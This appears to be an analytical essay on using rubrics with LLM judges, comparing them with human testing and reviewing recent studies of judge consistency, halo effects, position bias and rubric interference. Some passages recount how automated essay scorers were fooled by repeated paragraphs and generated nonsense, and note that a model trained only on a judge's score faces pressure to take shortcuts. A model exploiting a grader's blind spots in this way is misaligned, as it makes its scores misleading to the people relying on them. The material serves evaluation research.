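Richard Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the main causes of inflated scores are lax security and cheating by educators, not the stakes. He also objects that the 1991 study names neither the district nor the tests. That objection doesn't apply to Texas, where anyone could check the data. His argument about security and cheating might apply, since Texan teachers gave the state test to their own pupils. But cheating is also a response to the stakes, and it makes scores misleading just as coaching does.

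The gap between state tests and NAEP has been smaller in more recent years. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared the two across the country from 2009 to 2024. State tests overstated progress by about .05 standard deviations every two years, compared with .08 in two earlier studies. Part of the gap may reflect differences in what the tests cover. After statistical adjustment, the state results still sometimes estimated the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own small samples did.

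### Essays written to fool a machine

Automated essay scoring is a closer parallel to model judges. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), was trained to predict the scores that human readers gave to essays. Its early versions measured features that tended to accompany good writing, such as varied sentence structures, words that signal an argument ("therefore", "in conclusion") and vocabulary similar to that of high-scoring essays, but they could not assess whether the argument made sense.

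In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues at ETS explained the essay-scoring program e-rater to writing experts and invited them to write essays for a graduate admissions test that it would score too high or too low. The researchers then compared e-rater's marks with those of two trained readers. The experts found it easier to get marks that were too high than too low. One wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them dozens of times, and e-rater gave the essay its top score. Each repetition added more of the features that e-rater counted, and its formula did not penalise repetition.

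In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several students built the BABEL generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a long, grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. One essay on privacy included the sentence "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." A commercial scoring program called MY Access! gave the essay 5.4 out of 6 and rated it "advanced" for "focus and meaning". Although the program scored meaning separately, it was measuring other features that go along with meaning in essays by people who aren't trying to fool it.

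These demonstrations show what a determined writer can do, but not how often real candidates do it. Many important exams pair the program with a human reader, who would notice a page of nonsense. In 2018, Aoife Cahill and colleagues at ETS described a filter that detects BABEL essays. The filter blocks one trick, and ETS could build it only after someone had discovered that trick.

### Guessing what the interviewer wants

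Job candidates usually have to guess the criteria. Julia Levashina and colleagues reviewed 104 interviews, and candidates were told what the interview was meant to assess in only 5% of them. Candidates still try to give the impression they think the interviewer wants, which psychologists call impression management. It ranges from emphasising real achievements to inventing them. In a 2007 study by Levashina and Michael Campion, more than 90% of undergraduate job-seekers reported some faking in interviews. Between 28% and 75%, depending on the type of faking, reported behaviour closer to lying.

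This can mislead employers. *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Murray Barrick and colleagues, found that candidates' self-presentation, including their appearance and manner, was much more strongly related to interview ratings than to later job performance. The relationship with interview ratings was weaker in more structured interviews.

Martin Kleinmann and other psychologists measure how well candidates can guess the criteria by asking them what they think each question or exercise was assessing, then comparing their answers with the actual criteria. In 2007, Cornelius König, Kleinmann and colleagues put 95 candidates through a structured interview and an assessment centre. Those who guessed well in one tended to guess well in the other. How well they guessed in one also predicted how well they performed in the other, even after the researchers allowed for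 cognitive ability.

In 2013 Anne Jansen and colleagues compared how well people guessed the criteria in a simulated selection process with how their supervisors rated them at work. The better guessers were also rated better at their jobs. When the researchers statistically removed the influence of guessing ability, the selection scores predicted job performance less well. An employer might worry that guessing contaminates interview scores, since a good guesser can describe leadership without having much of it, but these results suggest that guessing ability also helps the scores predict performance.

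The likely reason is that many jobs require the same skill. A salesperson who can tell that an interviewer is looking for patience can probably also tell when a customer needs it. An employer who reveals the criteria may not find out who has this skill. Pia Ingold and colleagues found in 2016 that assessment centres predicted job performance better when candidates didn't know the criteria, although candidates who did know them felt they had a better chance to show what they could do.

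This defence of guessing applies only when the interviewer's criteria resemble the demands of the job and the candidate will keep reading situations correctly once hired. If interviewers reward confident talk when hiring for a job that requires careful checking, guessing the criteria correctly helps the candidate but misleads the employer.

### When knowing the criteria improves the work

Teachers who show pupils a rubric in advance want them to aim for the criteria. In a 2001 experiment, Heidi Andrade gave some eighth-grade classes a rubric for each of three essays, while other classes wrote the essays without one. The pupils with rubrics could name more qualities of good writing, but they scored significantly higher on only one of the three essays.

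Having pupils use a rubric to check their own drafts worked better than just handing it out. In *Putting Rubrics to the Test* (2008), Andrade, Ying Du and Xiaolei Wang had third- and fourth-graders read a model piece of writing, use it to list the qualities of a good story or essay, and then check their first drafts against a rubric. A comparison group also listed qualities and reviewed their drafts, but had neither the model nor the rubric. The first group's final pieces scored higher. Those pupils could use the criteria to find weaknesses before they finished, whereas a rubric handed out with the assignment may tell pupils what to aim for without showing them how to get there. A 2023 meta-analysis by Ernesto Panadero and colleagues found that rubrics raised academic performance by just under half a standard deviation on average.

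Such gains are hard to interpret because the markers in Andrade's 2008 experiment scored the work with the same criteria that the pupils had used to revise it. Pupils would score higher whether they had learned to organise an argument or only to add a sentence beginning "In conclusion". The 1991 test-score study avoided this problem by giving pupils a second test. The equivalent for rubrics would be to judge the work without the rubric, or to set a new kind of writing task and see whether the improvement carries over.

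The result should depend partly on the easiest way to meet each criterion. In the bicarbonate rubric, an answer can meet the criterion for the first dose only by recommending about 150 mEq, which is the right amount, so knowing the criterion improves the answer even if the writer cares only about the score. A criterion such as "shows awareness of the risks" is easier to meet with a stock sentence, so knowing it improves the answer only if the writer wants to do more than the marker can check.

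A rubric can also affect qualities it doesn't score. A pupil who learns to support claims with evidence may also think more clearly, even if no criterion mentions thinking. This is the case in the multitask model where effort on one task makes the other easier. A strict word limit can reverse the effect, because every sentence written for the rubric leaves less space for anything else. High stakes add to the pressure to look for shortcuts. A pupil revising a practice essay has less reason to do so than a school whose funding depends on the result, or a model whose training rewards only the score.

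## Do criteria bring a model's verdicts closer to those of experts?

Structure helps human judges partly by making them more consistent. The rise in agreement between interviewers, from .68 to .84, should by itself raise the correlation between interview scores and job performance by about 11%, because √(.84 ÷ .68) = 1.11. A model judge may have much less to gain. If its scores already have a reliability of .95, perfect consistency would improve their validity by less than 3%.

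Some model judges are already very consistent, so running them again does little to correct their errors. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five recent judges three times on the same items. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different scores in at most 2.2% of comparisons between runs, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3% to 9%, depending on the task. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, changed its score in 25% of comparisons on news summaries.

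Criteria might still help in two other ways, by teaching a judge what experts value and by replacing one hard judgment with several easy ones. Chen and colleagues make the second argument for yes-or-no criteria in their survey, because the judge decides only whether an answer has some quality, not how much. A judge can learn what experts value without giving a separate verdict on each criterion.

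### Splitting one verdict into several

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared overall verdicts with separate verdicts on individual criteria, using two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, as judges. The first task was marking school essays that had two sets of human scores, one for overall quality and one for separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. The second was checking whether 250 model-written answers followed their instructions. Three experts had rated those answers from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each requirement, such as whether the text contained exactly two tables.

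The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order each pair of items. Suppose experts rank three answers A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B. They agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

On instruction following, GPT-4o's tau was 0.536 when it gave an overall score and 0.167 when it answered the yes-or-no questions. Llama's fell from 0.470 to 0.166. If there were no ties, GPT-4o would have put 77% of pairs in the right order with the overall score and 58% with the questions. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the rule for combining the answers may be responsible. They used the share of "yes" answers, which counts every requirement equally, while an expert may care much more about some than others.

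That rule can explain only a small part of the fall. The two low figures were obtained when the judge answered all the questions in one call. When it answered each question in a separate call, tau was 0.464 for GPT-4o and 0.445 for Llama. Putting the questions together therefore accounts for about four-fifths of GPT-4o's fall and nine-tenths of Llama's. In the joint calls, both judges leaned heavily towards "yes", which looks much like a halo effect.

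The comparison also changes the human standard, because it checks the judge's overall scores against the experts' overall scores and its yes-or-no answers against theirs. The table below uses the humans' overall scores as the standard throughout. Every prompt included three scored examples, and the judge assessed each criterion in a separate call.

| Task | GPT-4o, overall score | GPT-4o, separate criteria | Llama, overall score | Llama, separate criteria |
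|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion essays | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Essays about a text, first set | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Essays about a text, second set | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Instruction following | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

Separate criteria made almost no difference on the essays, apart from Llama's drop on the opinion essays, and gave worse results on instruction following. The rule for combining the answers probably does matter here. When the researchers combined the experts' own yes-or-no answers in the same way, the result matched the experts' overall scores at only 0.534. The essay rule was also very strict, ranking one essay above another only if the first scored at least as well on every quality and better on at least one.

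Separate criteria helped GPT-4o judge the individual qualities of the opinion essays. Its overall scores matched the human overall scores at 0.437 with the full set of examples. Its scores for ideas, organisation, word choice and sentence fluency matched the corresponding human scores at 0.544 to 0.554, and its scores for spelling and grammar at 0.472. Huynh and colleagues point out that the overall rubric for these essays was unusually complex. Llama did not judge the individual qualities any better than the whole essays. Separate scores from GPT-4o could therefore show a pupil more accurately which part of an essay was weak, even though they hardly improved the ranking of whole essays.

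### The whole rubric in one prompt

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tests five ways to use a rubric on four benchmarks with expert grades. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 or 2025. The simplest method put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for one score. In two others, the judge gave separate verdicts, either on each item in the rubric or on smaller criteria that another model had derived from it. In the remaining two, software rewrote or optimised the prompt.

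The researchers measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, being one point off is an error of 20%. They report that the simplest method had an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baselines, which were weaker judges given the same rubric in the same way. These were GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus 1, an open model from 2023 built for grading. The reduction therefore measures the benefit of a stronger judge. Every judge in the experiment had a rubric, so the results can't show what the rubric itself contributed.

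Comparisons within the same model are more useful. The table shows the error as a percentage of the scale.

| Task | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Specialist biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
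| Attempts to order DNA online | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

Models did better with the whole rubric at once in seven of these eight comparisons. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did better item by item on the biology answers, where some rubrics had as many as 22 items. Two other small models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, also did better item by item on this task, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once, while larger ones manage well.

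Splitting did the most damage on the harmful requests, where it more than doubled the error for both models in the table. The raters only had to decide whether the response carried out the harmful request. A model then broke this question into several criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using artificial examples. The extra criteria may have given credit for features that don't settle the question, so bad criteria or bad weights could explain the loss just as well as splitting. In the biology and DNA tasks, the judge used items from the experts' own rubrics, and splitting did less damage.

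### What better criteria can add

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) included judges with no rubric. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, had to pick the better of two answers. One test used 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in subjects such as maths and coding, and the other used about 10,000 pairs that ordinary users had compared. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each judge chose correctly.

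| Criteria | GPT-4o, hard questions | GPT-4o, user preferences | Llama, hard questions | Llama, user preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the question and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria that a model wrote from the question alone made both judges much worse, and on the hard questions both did worse than chance. Criteria written with sample answers as well were much better, but in three of the four columns the judge still did slightly better with no rubric. Only the refined criteria were better than no rubric in every column.

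In the refinement method, called recursive rubric decomposition, a model drafts criteria after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to separate them. For the bicarbonate question, nearly every answer would meet "discusses the dose", but far fewer would meet "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours". The method then discards criteria that overlap, along with any that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. This last filter assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which isn't always true.

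Finally, the method gives less weight to criteria that tend to rise and fall together. Shen and colleagues justify this with an upper limit on the probability of a wrong verdict:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ × S² ÷ V)

S is the weighted total of how well each criterion separates the better answer from the worse one, and V is the variance of the weighted total of the criteria's errors. Suppose there are m equally useful criteria with equal weights, and their errors correlate at ρ. The formula then implies that they are worth as much as this number of independent criteria:

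m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Ten criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 10 ÷ 5.5 = 1.8 criteria with uncorrelated errors, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2. If the halo effect is strong, a longer rubric would therefore add very little.

The new weights raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard questions from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%. Most of the improvement over using no rubric came from the criteria themselves. This fits Dawes's finding that equal weights often work well.

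*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from how judges' marks were turned into a final score. The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, again all from 2024. It first compared older methods that used no human scores. Scoring each quality separately improved agreement with humans in seven of eight essay comparisons but reduced it in three of four summary comparisons. Checklists of simple questions improved agreement in three of four summary comparisons but only three of eight essay comparisons.

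Hong and colleagues' own system, RULERS, turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text, which software checks where it can. A statistical formula, fitted to 200 texts that humans have already scored, then converts the results into a grade. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement, penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. With GPT-4o mini judging argumentative essays, kappa rose from .46 for a single overall score to .71 for RULERS.

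Some of that gain came from the human scores rather than the checklist. When the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the judge's overall scores, agreement rose to .54, about a third of the improvement. With the checklist, the formula can weigh several marks instead of just one, which is close to the mechanical method that beat experts' impressions in hiring. On summaries, however, RULERS scored .40 and the adjusted overall score .37, a gap well within the margin of error.

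### Judges that agree with each other

A developer who has no expert scores may be tempted to use agreement among judges instead. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) had three judges rank 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The judges were GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model. When the judges gave overall scores from 1 to 10, the two that differed most gave only seven models the same rank. With yes-or-no criteria, they agreed on 14. After the researchers filtered out poor criteria, all three judges agreed on all 16.

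Malaquias Junior and colleagues drafted the criteria with Shen and colleagues' prompt but didn't use the recursive refinement. Their filters also used the same three judges' verdicts to remove any criterion that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, which makes the judges more likely to agree on the final ranking. The 14 matching ranks before filtering are better evidence that yes-or-no criteria make judges more interchangeable. But the study had no human ranking to show whether the judges agreed on the right order.

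Han and Kim tested this directly in October 2026. Their judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim split each rubric into smaller criteria and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those criteria to make them clearer, without seeing any human scores.

On news summaries, the judges agreed with each other more after the rewrite. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from .577 to .646. Their agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, didn't detectably change (−.007, 95% confidence interval −.037 to .021). On medical answers and chatbot conversations, the rewrite had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

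As a control, Claude also rewrote an equal number of the criteria it had left unchanged. On the summaries, this barely changed agreement among the judges. On all three tasks, agreement with humans was slightly higher after the control rewrite than after the targeted one, though chance could explain the differences.

A likely reason is that an editor can clarify a vague criterion in a way the experts didn't intend. Suppose a summary has to include "the important points". Some judges look only for the main event, while others also expect the background. Choosing one reading will make the judges agree more, but without human scores the editor can't know which reading the experts had in mind. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

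Judges also make many of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three fast, cheap judges from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", which return probabilities for the permitted answers and write no reasoning. The two kinds of model work so differently that they might be expected to make different errors.

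Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 errors that one decision model, Jev, had made with especially high confidence. The other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors. A panel of judges was never clearly more accurate than its best member, as one would expect if its members share errors. Averaging works better for interviewers, whose errors are more often random.

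On all seven sets of graded criteria, the model judges agreed with each other more than with humans. But human raters also disagree with each other, and in four of the six sets with several human raters, the judges matched the human consensus at least as well as individual raters matched their colleagues.

The clearest failure was on essays by people learning English. Human raters put 36% of their marks in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three ordinary judges put no more than about 4% there. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, came close to human accuracy on the same essays, so it was possible to apply the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, such as how much to expect of a learner. Sample essays can convey some of those conventions. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, adding examples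 and background information improved GPT-4o's agreement with humans on every essay criterion, though Llama's results were mixed.

### Matching the rubric to the task

Criteria seem most useful when they contain something the judge doesn't already know. A doctor who writes "recommends about 150 mEq" gives the judge a fact to check for. A model that writes criteria from the question alone can draw only on its own knowledge, which may explain why such criteria did so badly in Shen and colleagues' tests. Agreement also depends on the kind of question. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Emirtekin and Özarslan in which four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, agreed with human markers more on facts and definitions than on criteria that required inference.

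Baumartz and colleagues' results from November 2026 are encouraging for expert rubrics. They used 15 open models to mark 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine against 103 criteria. On 91 of the criteria, the best set-up could replace one human rater without reducing agreement among the raters. But the researchers tried 523 versions of the prompt and used human marks to pick the best, so a single prompt that was never checked against human marks can't be expected to do as well.

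To get an overall grade from a capable model, a good starting point is to put an expert's rubric and a few scored examples in a single prompt. Separate verdicts on each item make more sense when a small model has a long list to check, or when someone needs to know which requirement an answer missed. With a few hundred expert scores, a formula fitted to them combines the verdicts better than the share of "yes" answers does. Without those scores, equal weights are reasonable, except that a dangerous fault may need a rule that fails the answer outright.

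The choice between one prompt and several may matter less for newer judges. In Han and Kim's tests, presenting a rubric as a list of smaller criteria did not detectably change the judges' agreement with humans on any of the three tasks, though the judges still gave one score at the end. Rao and Callison-Burch's main findings were the same whether the judge assessed one criterion per call or all of them in one call. Separate calls cost roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Neither experiment repeats Huynh and colleagues' test, so a developer who puts many yes-or-no questions in one call should still check for a bias towards "yes".

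The experts also need to agree among themselves. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following task, the agreement between GPT-4o's overall scores and the experts' average was 0.792 when all three experts had given the same rating, but 0.220 when all three had given different ones. When experts disagree like this, they have to settle what they mean by a good answer before anyone can write criteria that bring a judge closer to it.

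## Does a model judge apply the criteria it is given?

A model judge can agree with experts without following its rubric, for instance if it would have scored the answers much as they did without one. It can also write a careful note on every criterion even though a general impression of the answer has already determined its verdict. To test whether a judge follows the rubric, researchers check whether its overall verdict fits its scores on the separate criteria. They also change the answer or the rubric and see whether the verdict changes as it should.

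### Does the overall verdict fit the separate scores?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted all six verdicts to scores from 1 to 5 and looked for the weights that best predicted the overall score from the other five:

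overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

unexplained share = sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between the overall scores and their average

The unexplained share would be 0% for a judge that always averaged its five scores and about 100% for one that chose its overall verdict at random. The table uses a more flexible version of the formula, which explained 2 to 4 percentage points more.

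| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Two features of the set-up probably inflate these figures. The first is that the prompt told the judge to choose weights for each question, but the formula uses the same weights for all of them. A judge that counted mainly correctness for a maths problem and mainly style for a poem would be following its instructions, yet the formula would fit its judgments badly. The second is that when software couldn't find a score in the judge's text, it recorded a tie. This happened in 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments, depending on the setting, but in only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's 26.2% is therefore easier to interpret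 than the 90% at the other end of the range.

A low figure wouldn't prove that the judge used the criteria either. If a judge liked an answer and then gave it high marks on every criterion, its separate scores would predict the overall verdict perfectly.

### One impression or several?

In the same experiment, scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. A long, accurate answer should score well on correctness and badly on conciseness, so correlations this high suggest a halo effect. Thorndike suspected a halo effect in officers' ratings when the correlations were below 0.4.

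But some of the correlation could be genuine. The models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model that can barely answer a question will lose on nearly every criterion. The judges' prompt also linked correctness and conciseness directly by stating that short answers typically score higher on both.

Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) tried to separate halo from real differences in quality. Twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam on five qualities. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of scoring well on each quality. If a judge that scores an essay above the prediction on one quality tends to do the same on the others, the leftover differences correlate, which is a sign of halo. The raw correlations between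 qualities ranged from .48 to .79, but the leftover correlations ranged from only .15 to .49. Claude Opus 4.6 was at .22, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was highest.

Human raters may be no better. When judges and trained raters scored the same two sets of English essays on the same qualities, the leftover correlation on the first set was .19 for the median judge and .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On the second set, it was .37 for the median judge and .53 and .59 for the humans. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for judges and humans, had given the opposite result. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the results depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted.

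Scoring each quality in a separate call reduced the halo effect. When six of the cheaper judges scored the Brazilian essays this way, the median leftover correlation fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six. Feuer and colleagues also scored some criteria alone. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Halo may therefore have little effect on the ranking of very different models but still hide which part of an answer was weak.

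### Predicting the verdict without the answer

A judge's verdict should depend on the answer as well as the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on about 43,000 HealthBench criteria. They trained a classifier to predict those verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on criteria the judge marked as met and its accuracy on those marked as unmet) was between .80 and .88, depending on which model wrote the answers, compared with .50 for guessing.

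This could mean that the wording of a criterion sways the judge, or that some criteria are harder to meet. A teacher who knows that one exam question is much harder than the rest can predict that most pupils will get it wrong, but we can't tell from those predictions whether the examiner read the papers. The answers here came from small models, which would often fail to meet a demanding criterion.

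Human marks can be predictable too. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on one set of chatbot answers, a fixed guess that ignored the answer matched the human marks 60.0% of the time. Their three ordinary judges, all from 2026, read the answers and matched the marks 39% to 55% of the time. The human raters had also read the answers, so a predictable verdict isn't evidence that the judge ignored the text.

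### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments to address the problem of difficulty. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers to the same HealthBench question, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge then assessed each answer separately. The table compares its verdicts on 493 pairs with the results expected from coin tosses.

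| Verdicts on the two answers | Judge | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% | 25% |
| Criterion satisfied both times | 21.7% | 25% |
| Criterion violated both times | 22.7% | 25% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% | 25% |

The judge was right about roughly 60% of the individual answers. It got both verdicts wrong in a surprisingly high share of pairs, which may be partly because the answers were machine-written. The researchers inspected the pairs, but a 7-billion-parameter model may not always have written a medical answer that violated the criterion as intended. In addition, some HealthBench criteria describe faults, so "satisfying" one could mean either committing the fault or avoiding it.

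In the second experiment, the answer stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of 1,000 cases when Gemma had written the answer, and in 32.2% when Llama had. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "recommends about 150 mEq" and "advises against giving 150 mEq". The judge said that the answer failed both versions in 82.4% of cases for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama. It said that the answer met both in just 0.8% and 3.1% of cases, and only those are likely to be contradictions.

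Other tests suggest that judges do respond to content. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu altered increasing shares of the sentences in answers to HealthBench and to WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Negating sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant sentences often lowered the score by a quarter only after more than 35% of the text had been changed. This may be due more to the rubric than to the judge, because a judge that follows the rubric exactly will ignore irrelevant material if no criterion penalises it.

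Some rubrics determine the score almost completely. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), an AI system turned exams into rubrics, and cheap and expensive judges used them to mark the same answers. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all of the rubric's influence came from the official answer it contained.

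The Brazilian essays had no official answer, and the judges applied the same rubric to them with very different severity. On a 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Even with the same rubric, each judge has to set its own standard for how well an essay is argued, whereas a rubric that gives the right dose leaves little to decide.

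### When one criterion affects another

A judge's rating of an answer's factual support shouldn't change because the prompt also asks about readability. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers at Peking University and Tencent show that such ratings often do change, an effect they call rubric interference. In one example, an answer filled in a blank about business ethics with a plausible term but cited no source. Judging factual support alone, Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 out of 5 and wrote that the idea was accurate. With two other criteria in the prompt, it lowered that score to 2 and wrote that the answer offered no evidence at all. The answer's comprehension score rose from 3 to 4.

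The researchers compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging all of them in one call. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. The second figure largely follows from the first. If an answer has ten criteria and each verdict has an independent 88.7% chance of matching, all ten will match 30% of the time. Random variation can't explain the mismatches, since repeated runs of the same prompt gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time.

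Interference grew with the number of criteria in the rubric. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions whose answers are scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the prompt and 0.36 points with eight. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts.

The proposed remedy is to train the judge to match the verdicts it gives when it sees one criterion at a time. The judge first writes a single response covering all the criteria. A slowly updated copy of the same model then processes each part of that response with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's, so the method needs no human marks. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result before and after training.

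| Judge | All verdicts match, HealthBench | All verdicts match, ResearchQA | Joint verdicts agree with GPT-4.1, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

Training made most of the judges more consistent, but it moved Qwen3-8B's verdicts further from those of GPT-4.1, the stronger model used as a reference. Before training, the two larger judges agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged the criteria separately than when they judged them together. The two smaller judges agreed with it more often when they judged the criteria together. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can sometimes provide useful context.

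These judges are from 2024 and 2025. Rao and Callison-Burch got similar results from 2026 judges in separate and joint calls, but that doesn't rule out interference, because individual verdicts can change in both directions and leave the average unchanged.

### Order, labels and wording

A criterion with five described score levels resembles a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour options in particular positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the list of levels so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. Yes-or-no criteria may not avoid the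 problem, because for five of the six judges the bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine.

The order of the criteria also affected the scores. When one prompt covered several criteria, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score, and the effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. The largest change was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B.

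Such shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues compared rankings from the usual order of score levels with rankings averaged over ten orders. The top answer out of four differed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since whole-number scores often tie and averages rarely do. In training, though, even a broken tie changes which answer the policy learns from.

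Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, and neither more reasoning nor a different randomness setting reliably removed the bias. Two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked better. Three orders produced 70% of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten orders did, while running the usual order ten times produced only 8%.

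The order and labels of the score levels also affect a model judge's scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested listing the levels from 5 down to 1, shuffling them, and replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed its score on 16% to 28% of answers, depending on the change and the benchmark, and Qwen3-8B on up to 46%. Overall agreement with human scores changed much less. For example, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on one benchmark went from .567 to .584 when the levels ran from 5 to 1.

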